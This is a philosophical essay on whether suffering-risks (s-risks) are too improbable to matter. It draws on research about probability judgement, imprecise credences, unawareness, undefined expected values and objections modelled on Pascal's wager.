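When asked whether the future might contain far more suffering than the past, a person might think of war, tyranny and farming. If the question mentions simulated minds and threats between interplanetary powers, they may think about those instead and find the whole idea less likely. People who reject s-risks one scenario at a time may therefore be reacting partly to the choice of examples.

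The variety of the examples also affects people's estimates. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai ran four experiments with a total of 1,115 people for *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. They asked, for example, how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse than when they were similar. In a pilot with 86 people, the average for descriptions with no examples fell between the averages for similar and diverse examples. The Center for Reducing Suffering's examples of digital minds, farmed animals and authoritarian rule are diverse, so they may raise estimates, while three scenarios about rogue AI might lower them.

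Giving a probability for each item on a list can also make the overall outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read about one kind of flea, some read a list of seven kinds, and some read the same list with a probability of around 8% for each kind, adding up to 58%. They then rated how likely the infection seemed on a slider without numbers, scored from 0 to 100. Among the 376 people in the analysis, the average rating was 56 for one kind of flea, 61 for the plain list and 48 for the list with probabilities.

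In another of their experiments, people rated a side effect as less likely when they were told about an extra cause, even though that cause made it very slightly more likely. People who read that a medicine gave 70% of users a headache through one protein rated the risk at 7.5 out of 10. Those who also read that a second protein caused headaches in another 0.001% rated it at 6.9.

The aggregation argument similarly presents s-risks as many scenarios that are each very unlikely. Readers who respond like Karmarkar and Kupor's participants will underestimate the total probability, so defenders of the argument may weaken their case by stressing how unlikely each scenario is.

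The effect may come from a minority of people. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalyses the original data and reports that most participants gave answers near the stated total, while a few gave extremely low ones. It also reports a repeat of the flea experiment in which 200 people were asked to explain their answers. The effect appeared again, but only among those whose explanations did not mention the 58%. Some participants had averaged the separate probabilities instead of adding them.

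That makes the effect look more like a mistake in arithmetic than a general change in how likely things feel. It could still be common with s-risks, because nobody can tell readers the correct total, so they have to combine the scenarios themselves. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which is impossible, and that the pattern of errors fits averaging the two likelihoods. A reader who averages 1,000 scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, will get 1 in 100,000, and adding more scenarios with the same probability won't change the result.

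In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to less than 100%. They attribute both this error and the opposite one, totals above 100%, to the evidence people bring to mind for each possibility.

A critic can therefore cite the doctors' 164% to argue that lists make people overestimate risk, and a defender can cite the car mechanics to argue that short lists make people underestimate it. Neither result shows whether a particular estimate of s-risks is too high or too low, which depends on what the list includes, how typical its examples seem and whether the reader adds or averages the probabilities.

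### Very small numbers

Judging s-risk scenarios also involves probabilities far smaller than those of a faulty battery or a kidney infection. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had earlier asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate the yearly number of deaths in the United States from 40 causes, after telling them the figure for motor vehicle accidents. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They estimated 183 deaths from botulism, when the true figure was about 2, and about 24,000 from heart disease, when it was 738,000.

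An error like the one for botulism would matter a great deal on a long list. If 1,000 independent scenarios each have a true probability of 1 in 10 million, the chance that at least one happens is about 0.01%. Someone who overestimates each probability by a factor of 90 would put that chance at about 0.9%.

But people who call something practically impossible are also wrong more often than they expect. In a related experiment, Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what the odds were that their answer was right. Answers given at odds of a million to one or more were right only 90% of the time. This counts against a critic who confidently puts s-risks at one in a million. It does not mean the critic should say 10%, because guessing between two causes of death gives the right answer half the time, and detailed stories about the future almost never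 come true.

People who know little about a subject may also divide their credence evenly among the options they see. They would start from 50% for an s-risk if the options were "s-risk" and "no s-risk", but from 10% if the s-risk were listed alongside nine other futures. Their estimate then depends on how the options are divided, which psychologists call partition dependence. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated experiments published by Fox and Rottenstreich in 2003, with 603 Americans. They found the effect in several of the original scenarios, though weaker than before, and no consistent support for it in others. The tendency is therefore real but unreliable, so counting the options is not enough to correct an estimate for it.

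### Existing estimates of s-risks

Few people have published a number for the probability of an s-risk. Writers on the subject mostly compare it in words with the probability of extinction, as Daniel and Hilton do. To use a phrase such as "much less likely" in a formula, readers must first choose a number for it, and two readers could choose numbers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

One writer drew a map of possible s-risk scenarios, and a reader asked whether anyone had assigned even very rough probabilities to the outcomes on it. The writer replied that nobody had, at least "not in any principled way". Knowing little about the risks, the reader had been treating the outcomes on the map, and the good futures it left out, as about equally likely. Dividing probability evenly like this makes an estimate depend on how many outcomes the map includes.

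The writer had warned readers that the map did not show the likely future, because it concentrated on what could go wrong and some of its scenarios might be highly improbable. A map that included very good futures would have needed many more entries. The writer thought very good outcomes were much more likely than very bad ones, since a future civilisation would want to bring about the good ones, while the worst outcomes require things to go wrong in very specific ways. The writer considered it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad outcomes as similarly likely.

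Some surveys of AI researchers group "extremely bad" outcomes with human extinction, so the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to futures with vast suffering. Suppose that respondents give the combined category 5%. The implied probability of an s-risk from AI is 0.5% if one in ten of the futures they have in mind involves vast suffering, and 0.005% if one in 1,000 does. The 5% also leaves out s-risks that do not come from AI, and any future with vast suffering that respondents would not call extremely bad because it contains even more happiness.

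A survey could ask about vast suffering separately, but its designers would still have to decide whether to offer it as one option or several, how to describe the alternatives and whether to give examples. The experiments with doctors and travellers suggest that each of these choices could change the answers.

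## The reply that these probabilities cannot be estimated

Critics can explain the shortage of published estimates by saying that nobody is in a position to know how probable an s-risk is. They can mean four different things by this. The available estimates may be too noisy to trust. The evidence may support a range of probabilities but no single figure within it. There may be possibilities nobody has thought of, which leaves nothing to base a number on. Or the future may have no expected value even if every probability were known. Defenders of the aggregation argument need a separate answer to each.

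### Noisy estimates

Forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they extend further into the future. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025) cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose 20-year study of political and economic experts found that their accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. The International Monetary Fund's main economic forecasts cover no more than two years. Some demographers think nobody should forecast populations beyond about 30 years, although population depends on fewer variables than most things people try to predict. An s-risk might be centuries away, or much further.

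Kruus adds an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. The course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can predict future knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it.

Kruus uses these points to question the belief that the long-term future will be good on balance, but they also weaken confident predictions that it will be bad. A forecaster who can't tell which futures contain s-risks has no grounds for putting the total probability of s-risks at either 10% or 1 in a million.

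Noise also tends to push a very small probability up. Suppose someone finds it equally plausible that the total is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Their credence should be the average, about 1 in 2,000, because the higher figure contributes almost all of it. The average would fall to about 2 in a million only if they were 99.9% sure of the lower figure.

The critic can object that "equally plausible" is another guess. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from a method that produces alarming numbers for almost anything, it should get much less than half the weight, but nobody knows how much less. The critic is then denying that there are any weights to average with, rather than complaining that the estimates are noisy.

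### A range in place of a number

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of black is below 1/3, and the second only if it is above 1/3, so no single probability fits both.

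Some philosophers respond by allowing imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the idea has a long history and has attracted growing interest.

For s-risks the range could be very wide. Suppose each of 1,000 independent scenarios has a probability somewhere between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10,000. The limits of the total are:

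lowest total = 1 − (1 − 0.000000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000001, or 1 in a million

highest total = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

The top of this range is about 95,000 times the bottom. Without the assumption of independence, the range is wider, from 1 in a billion (if the scenarios only ever happen together) to 10% (if no two can happen together). A longer list raises the range but does little to narrow it. With 10,000 independent scenarios, the total lies between 1 in 100,000 and 63%, so the top is still about 63,000 times the bottom.

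Defenders have a good answer to the bottom of the range. The total is 1 in a million only if all 1,000 scenarios have their lowest probability. If ten of them have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total is about 0.1%. To defend the low figure, a critic therefore has to be right about nearly every scenario. This is easier if one belief lowers all the probabilities, such as the belief that civilisation will never spread beyond Earth, but then the critic should argue for that belief rather than appeal to general ignorance.

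### What to do with a range

An expected value calculation needs a single probability, so people with imprecise credences need another decision rule. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the best-known rules. They can lead to quite different decisions about s-risks.

Take a donor with three options. One grant would prevent 1,000 units of suffering that will otherwise certainly happen. Another would remove the whole risk of an s-risk that would cause a million units (no real grant could do this, but it keeps the sums short). A third would split the money and do 40% of each job. The table gives the expected suffering that remains after each grant:

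| Total probability of an s-risk | Prevent the certain harm | Remove the s-risk | Split the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 601 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 9.5% | 95,000 | 1,000 | 57,600 |

Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) is a cautious rule that ranks each option by its worst expected result across the range. It favours removing the s-risk, because doing so never leaves more than 1,000 units. Γ-maximax ranks each option by its best expected result. It favours preventing the certain harm, because doing so might leave only 1 unit.

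Maximality is more permissive. According to the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, one prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set, and may choose any option unless one prefers another to it. No grant in the table beats another at every probability, so the donor may choose any of the three.

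E-admissibility permits only options that are best at some probability in the range, so it rules out splitting the money. Preventing the certain harm is better if the probability is below 1 in 1,000, removing the s-risk is better if it is above 1 in 1,000, and both are better than the split if it is exactly 1 in 1,000.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range. They also all agree with ordinary expected utility if the range shrinks to one number.

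The advice to be cautious helps defenders less than the table suggests, because it depends on what the donor measures. If the donor counts suffering prevented rather than suffering that remains, the certain grant always scores 1,000, while the s-risk grant scores between 1 and 95,000. Γ-maximin then favours the certain grant. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same result under both measures, since they compare the options at one probability at a time.

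So a wide range of probabilities does not by itself justify ignoring s-risks. With these numbers, maximality and E-admissibility permit the donor to work on s-risks but do not require it, so they do not make s-risks a priority. The range matters only because it includes the break-even probability of 1 in 1,000. If the s-risk would cause a trillion units of suffering, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in a billion, which is below the whole range for independent scenarios. All four rules would then favour removing the s-risk, even if the donor is extremely unsure of its probability, provided the donor accepts stakes that large and counts them in full.

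This makes the bottom of the range very important, and a critic may ask how anyone knows it is as high as 1 in a million.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, study decisions by people who have not thought of everything relevant. They count a person as aware of a possibility if the person could take it into account without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness can therefore come from a gap in human knowledge or from forgetfulness. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal did not consider climate change, though it is now one of the best reasons for their decision.

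A natural way to allow for unawareness is to add a "catch-all" for everything not yet thought of to the list and give it a probability. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense if the catch-all is supposed to cover every remaining way the world might be. Nobody has the idea of the complete set of possibilities that they would need in order to subtract the known ones and grasp what is left.

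Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest version, a "subjective catch-all", which stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out. Someone deciding whether to go to the beach might give sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some other weather 0.2. A government considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might like the plan in every outcome it can describe, but reject it because earlier technologies have had bad effects that nobody foresaw. They think the government can still give the plan a rough expected value.

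They also propose a way to check such numbers. People who expect to become aware of more possibilities should already hold the credences that they expect to have, on average, afterwards. If a researcher puts the total probability of s-risks at 1%, but expects it to average 2% once someone has found the missing scenarios, the researcher should say 2% now. There is an exception for people who expect their judgement to become distorted, for example by drugs or by a very disruptive experience. (Critics may wonder whether several years of reading about dystopias would qualify.)

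This rule makes credences consistent but doesn't supply them. The researcher still has to know how such revisions usually turn out, and s-risks have no record of forecasts that later proved right or wrong. The growth of the list is poor evidence of how they turn out, because the list also grows when people divide old scenarios into smaller ones. An unforeseen scenario can only add to the total, but an unforeseen fact, such as a physical obstacle to running minds on computers, could lower it by making scenarios already on the list less probable.

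Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all can have a probability. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces the argument to Wesley Salmon, who wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability". People judge how likely a theory is by comparing it with the evidence. A physicist in the 1890s could do this for two existing theories, but could hardly do it for a theory not yet invented.

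De Canson disagrees, arguing that people can know a good deal about a possibility they cannot describe. For example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry collections might receive a wrapped book. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book is quite likely to be something else. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that nobody has yet formulated the true theory. Some possibilities on the list are also no easier to judge than the catch-all. A person with no training in physics understands the names of two rival theories no better than "some other theory".

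These examples show that a catch-all can sometimes have a probability, because the person has relevant background evidence, such as the giver's taste or the history of physics. The closest evidence s-risk researchers have is the history of technology, which contains many surprises and some terrible ones, including factory farming. This supports assigning some probability to unforeseen s-risks. But no past surprise has caused suffering on the scale of an s-risk, so the history doesn't show whether that probability should be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

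### An argument for suspending judgement

DiGiovanni (2025), who has also written a guide to reducing s-risks, gives the most detailed version of the objection. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he argues that unawareness leaves people unable to say which actions are best for the world as a whole.

DiGiovanni starts with the known possibilities and a catch-all, and divides each into more specific versions. For instance, "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a future in which the AI leaves humans nothing and one in which it leaves them 1% of the space it can reach. Since we can't determine how likely each version is, he uses a set of probability distributions. One might give the two versions 80% and 20%, and another 20% and 80%. Each action has a set of expected values, one for each distribution. He counts one action as better than another only if it has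 the higher expected value under all of them, as in maximality.

The same method gives a range for the probability of an s-risk, even with no catch-all. If an s-risk has a 1 in 10 chance in one version of the AI takeover and almost none in the other, its probability after a takeover is about 8% with the 80–20 weights and about 2% with the 20–80 weights. More detailed versions would have the same problem, since each also covers many different futures.

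The catch-all is harder because the known possibilities are not a random sample of all possibilities. People notice what interests them, talk to others who share their interests, and may favour ideas that make their own projects look worthwhile. The whole set might be much better than the sample, much worse or about the same, and DiGiovanni sees no way to correct for the bias without knowing its direction. Lists of s-risks seem especially prone to this bias, because people who look for ways the future could contain vast suffering will find them, and have less reason to look for unknown ways it might not.

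Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who favour work on the long-term future, argue that unawareness threatens precise expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does, since in both cases people lack information and can still weigh the possibilities. In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni answers this objection to his argument by arguing that people facing ordinary uncertainty can specify the outcomes they are weighing.

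Richard Ngo, another critic, points out that people make everyday decisions without thinking of everything, and nobody concludes that they have no reason to choose one option over another. DiGiovanni answers that everyday decisions seldom depend on how someone fills in the missing details, because people understand the situation well enough or have succeeded in similar ones. He thinks judgements about the whole future do depend on how those details are filled in.

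Whether he is right about s-risks depends partly on the stakes. In the donor's example, if a million units of suffering are at stake, the choice between the two main grants depends on which probability the donor arbitrarily picks from the range. If a trillion are at stake, the choice depends on that pick only if unawareness also brings the bottom of the range below 1 in a billion or leaves the donor unsure whether the grant would reduce the risk at all.

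DiGiovanni's argument is of limited use to a critic who wants to dismiss s-risks in particular, because it applies equally to preventing extinction and to any other action judged by its effects on the whole future. It also does not support the claim that s-risks are improbable. DiGiovanni says that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. He adds that those who think it acceptable to ignore effects they know nothing about should arguably favour causes with nearer-term results.

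### When the future has no expected value

Even complete knowledge of the probabilities might not be enough. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, introduces the problem with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The payoff depends on how many tosses that takes, and alternates between gains and losses:

| Tosses needed | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
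|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

The table has infinitely many rows. If a player adds the last column in the order shown, the sum approaches about 0.69. If the player adds the same entries but takes two losses after each gain, it approaches about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Since the game gives no reason to prefer one order over another, it has no expected value, even though every probability and payoff is known.

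Wilkinson argues that the real future may have the same defect. Life could spread into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe stops a disaster in one from reaching the others. Each cluster might die out or found new ones, and life in them might be good or miserable on average. In Wilkinson's model, huge totals become less probable as they get larger, but so slowly that the good futures contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, which makes the sum undefined.

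If the model has any probability above zero, however small, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, just as a gamble with a small chance of leading to the Pasadena game has an undefined expected value. Someone who cared only about suffering would also be unable to rank their options, because they would count only the negative half of the sum, which makes expected suffering infinite under every option.

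Despite this problem, there is a definite probability that at least one s-risk scenario happens, and people who act on any risk above some threshold can still use it. But multiplying that probability by scale, which is supposed to show that s-risks are a priority, no longer works. It fails for every other cause too. If expected value were the only guide, saving a child's life would be no better than doing nothing, which Wilkinson considers absurd.

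Wilkinson discusses two solutions. One is to treat each further unit of happiness or suffering as mattering less than the last. This would weaken the case for prioritising s-risks considerably. If the badness of suffering grew with its cube root, for example, a future with a million times as much suffering would be only a hundred times as bad. The other, which Wilkinson prefers, is to keep the usual attitude to risk and add stronger principles for comparing options whose expected values are undefined. Several existing proposals can't handle the model of the future, but Wilkinson describes one that may. If it works, the missing expected value is no special obstacle to prioritising s-risks.

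### Who has to prove what

Baumann puts the burden of proof on critics and thinks that ruling out s-risks entirely would take unusual optimism about the future. Defenders can add that people who dismiss s-risks are making a probability estimate too.

This is a strong reply to someone who says both that nobody can know the probability and that it is too small to matter, because the two claims contradict each other. A person can be 99.9999% sure that a lottery ticket won't win only because they know how many tickets there are, and critics of s-risks have no comparable figure on which to base their confidence.

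The aggregation argument is weaker against a critic who declines to give any number, because its conclusion that the total probability is too high to ignore is also an estimate. If nobody can tell whether the total is that high, neither side has shown what it set out to show.

Defenders may then reply that money has to go somewhere, so refusing to judge in practice means giving s-risks nothing. DiGiovanni answers a similar point by saying that having to choose does not give anyone a reason to choose one option over the other. The donor with the wide range also has to pick a grant, and maximality still permits any of the three.

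### The analysis may be wrong

A critic who does produce a tiny number faces another difficulty. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a calculation of a very small risk may itself contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake can easily be greater than the risk it reports. Nick Bostrom used the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It amounts to this:

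probability of disaster = (chance the analysis is sound × probability if sound) + (chance it is flawed × probability if flawed)

The space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, is a good example. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). Someone who was 90% sure of the managers' figure and 10% sure of the engineers' should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure.

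Suppose, similarly, that a critic's analysis gives an s-risk scenario a probability of 1 in a billion. If the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the scenario has a 1 in 100 chance if it is, then the scenario's overall probability is about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed.

The argument also applies to high estimates, but with much less force. If a defender's analysis gives 10%, and there is an even chance that the analysis is worthless and the true figure is close to zero, the estimate falls only to about 5%. Doubt about an analysis can make a tiny probability thousands of times larger, but the doubt would have to be very strong to make a large probability thousands of times smaller.

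The height of the floor depends on the probability of the scenario if the analysis is flawed, which critics say nobody knows. If that probability is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100, the scenario ends up at about 2 in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. For the shuttle, the figure came from the engineers' experience, but for s-risks it would have to come from the same sort of judgement as before.

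The total also depends on how many separate mistakes there could be. If the critic has analysed 1,000 independent scenarios, and each analysis might contain its own mistake, the floor of 1 in 100,000 applies to each and the total is about 1%. But the analyses may have a common cause of error, such as a shared assumption that digital minds can't suffer. The total then can't be much more than 1 in 1,000, the chance that the assumption is wrong.

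The same argument gives a minimum probability to any far-fetched disaster that someone can describe, including the possibility that research on s-risks somehow causes one. It is therefore a good reason not to round very small probabilities down to zero, but it can't show that s-risks are more probable than other speculative dangers, because it raises the estimates for those too.

### A lower bar for bigger disasters

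Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Defenders can use this principle without a precise estimate of the probability.

Price's own case is about extinction caused by AI, not s-risks. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with the justice system, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that the side whose mistakes would do more harm should face the heavier burden of proof, so he expects much stronger evidence from people who want to set a catastrophic risk aside than from people who want others to look at it.

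His reply to the complaint that such risks have no objective probabilities is that risk managers nearly always work with rough, disputed estimates based on expert judgement. They have no alternative, because doing nothing is also a choice.

He suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to where the threshold should be. Airlines have about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as an upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that might threaten the human species. If the same threshold applies to s-risks, the total probability of the 1,000 independent scenarios exceeds it even at the bottom of their range, where it is 1 in a million. Without independence, the total could be as low as 1 in a billion, which is below the threshold.

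Price's principle also depends on experts. In response to the worry that it would let any sufficiently large threat block everything, Price says that a practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part that failed, and leading computer scientists have warned about extinction from AI. The case for s-risks is weakest on this point, because the people who warn about them are a much smaller group and nobody has experience of what they warn about.

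Even if s-risks meet the threshold for deserving attention, so do engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extinction caused by AI, and the threshold doesn't rank the risks that meet it. Price wants people to work on the immediate and long-term risks of AI together, but accepts that limited time and money will force choices.

The case for studying s-risks is easier to make. In the donor's example, evidence that put the total clearly above or below 1 in 1,000 would settle the choice between the two main grants under every rule, and research could cost far less than acting on the wrong answer. Research would be worth little if it could not narrow the range, but whether it can is partly testable. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods both in fields where new considerations have often overturned earlier conclusions and in fields where they seldom have, to see which methods remain reliable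 as such discoveries become more frequent.

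## Comparison with Pascal's wager

Under Price's principle, people should take an unlikely disaster more seriously the worse it would be. To critics of s-risk work, this sounds like Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God that many philosophers reject. The Center for Reducing Suffering expects the comparison and opens its essay with the wager. If the aggregation argument has the same structure as the wager, it may have the same faults.

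### The wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal left the wager in the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that people who cannot settle the question should still believe, or take steps towards believing, because that is the best bet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, Alan Hájek sets out the standard modern version with a table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite values:

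| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected values are:

wager for God = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

wager against God = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = a finite number

The result is the same for any p above zero. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in a trillion chance that God exists has as much reason to believe as someone who thinks the chance is even, whatever they would have to give up to live a religious life. The argument doesn't apply only to people who put the probability at exactly zero, because zero times infinity is treated as zero in these calculations.

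### What infinity does to the sum

Infinity makes the wager work for every positive probability, but it also makes the wager useless as a guide. Anthony Duff and Hájek pointed out that belief is not the only option with infinite expected value. Someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads:

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞

Wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins, which philosophers call a mixed strategy, has the same infinite expected value as wagering for God outright. Hájek adds that a person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value too. So does a determined effort not to believe, since it might fail. Every act therefore has the same expected value, and expected value no longer favours belief.

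Bradley Monton replied that someone who tosses tails is back where they started, with the same reason to toss again, and will get heads eventually. His argument assumes that the odds stay the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with an example of Robertson's. In it, a person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and wagers for God as soon as one particular number comes up. The chance that it never comes up is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches ½, so someone who followed this plan for ever would have only an even chance of becoming a believer.

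Defenders of the wager can instead change how they compare infinite rewards. In *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, Jackson and Rogers describe two heavens with the same endless happiness, one with a 0.000001 chance of entry and the other with a 0.999999 chance. Anyone would choose the better odds, although the usual expected value calculation gives both options infinite value.

A simpler repair makes the reward finite but very large. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, observe that Pascal has a limited number of readers, so the positive probabilities they give to God's existence have a minimum. If that minimum is 1 in a trillion, and a religious life means giving up one unit of happiness, then a heaven worth ten trillion units is enough to persuade them all. Its expected value to the most doubtful reader is 10 units. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe halves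 that to 5, so mixed strategies no longer tie with belief.

The aggregation argument already uses finite stakes. If an act would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million units of suffering, it prevents 10 units in expectation. Tossing a coin to decide whether to do it prevents 5, and going out for a hamburger prevents roughly none. The mixed-strategy objection therefore fails against the aggregation argument, as long as the argument's defenders do not treat s-risks as infinitely bad.

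Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a small chance of catastrophic warming might outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, and some readers took him to mean that the cost could be infinite. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, explains why an infinite cost would give no guidance. High emissions might cause catastrophe, but so might cutting them, if the cuts led to a depression and then a nuclear war, and multiplying either probability by an infinite cost gives infinity. If the cost is enormous but finite, high emissions have the higher expected cost because they are more likely to lead to catastrophe. Wilkinson's model of the future could reintroduce infinite sums, but they would be a problem for every cause.

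### Many scenarios, better evidence and other people's suffering

The reward in Pascal's wager is infinite, so one hypothesis with any nonzero probability is enough to make the expected value infinite, and adding more hypotheses would not increase it. With finite stakes, the expected value depends on the probability, which is why defenders of s-risk work add up scenarios.

Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that worries about Pascal's wager are unlikely to apply to efforts to reduce a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. He also thinks people who work on a risk of 1 in 1,000 are mistaken if they believe this means they have fallen for the wager. The comparison applies to someone who would give s-risks the same priority at a probability of 1 in a trillion as at 1 in 100, but not to Baumann's claim that their probability is too high to neglect. That claim may still be wrong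 for other reasons.

Pascal's wager also differs in the kind of evidence available. Pascal wrote that "Reason can decide nothing here", so his argument had to work without evidence that God exists. People who think his God is more probable than other gods usually rely on scripture or tradition. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, Duncan considers scripture extremely weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians, partly because the Gospel writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events.

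Baumann can cite factory farming, which nobody doubts exists. That is much better evidence than a disputed miracle, although it does not show that a civilisation will ever grow large enough for an s-risk.

Pascal appealed to self-interest, and Voltaire found his talk of winnings "a bit indecent and childish". That complaint does not apply to s-risk work, which would mostly benefit strangers who do not exist yet. The wager also requires people to believe something without enough evidence, which W. K. Clifford thought harmed society by encouraging credulity. People can reduce a risk without such a belief, just as, in Rendall's example, they insure their houses without believing the houses will burn down next year.

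Pascal's gambler risks only a few of their own pleasures, whereas a donor who funds research on s-risks instead of mosquito nets risks the health of other people, who have not agreed to the bet. The donor's unselfish motive makes the gamble more admirable but no more likely to succeed.

### Rival gods

The best-known objection to the wager is that Pascal's God is not the only possible god. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way. J. L. Mackie added that salvation might belong to the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. To show how easy it is to invent more candidates, James Cargile suggested that for every real number there could be a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else.

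Jackson and Rogers show that rival religions can make the expected values in Pascal's wager undefined. If Christianity and Islam each offer their own believers heaven and everyone else hell, belief in either has an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Disbelief still looks worse, because it leads to hell in both cases. But there might also be an afterlife, governed by undiscovered laws of nature, in which atheists are happy for ever and believers suffer. If this has a positive probability, all three choices have undefined expected values.

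Even a single religion can have a rival that rewards the opposite conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who do not.

Duncan thinks that merely describing such a god is not enough to defeat the wager. He replaces infinity with a finite reward, H, large enough to swamp any earthly benefit. In a choice between Christianity and disbelief, the difference in expected value is then approximately:

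H × (probability of a god who saves Christians − probability of a god who saves sceptics)

If the Christian God has a probability of 0.00002 and a rival god has a probability of 0.00001, Christianity is by far the better bet, although both gods are very unlikely. The two possibilities cancel out only if they are equally probable.

Duncan then argues that nobody can tell which of the two gods is more probable. Scripture is evidence for the god who saves Christians. But it would be odd for a good god to provide too little evidence for Christianity and then save only those who believed it anyway. A god who saved people for respecting the lack of evidence would also be odd, though slightly less so. Duncan concludes that any difference between the two probabilities is at most a tiny fraction of a percentage point, which is too small for human judgement to detect.

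Some defenders of the wager break the tie in other ways. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because no tradition supports them, and William Lycan and George Schlesinger think that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than the alternatives. Historical precedent could similarly break the tie for s-risks.

### Opposite scenarios for the same act

The objection also applies to disasters unrelated to religion. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which a plausible climate model predicts that burning fossil fuels will lead to human extinction, and a plausible economic model predicts that giving them up will lead to collapse, nuclear war and extinction. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report Neil Manson's general version, which is that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution,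 the possibility that the precaution itself will lead to catastrophe is enough to forbid it. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use a similar reply against Pascal's mugging.

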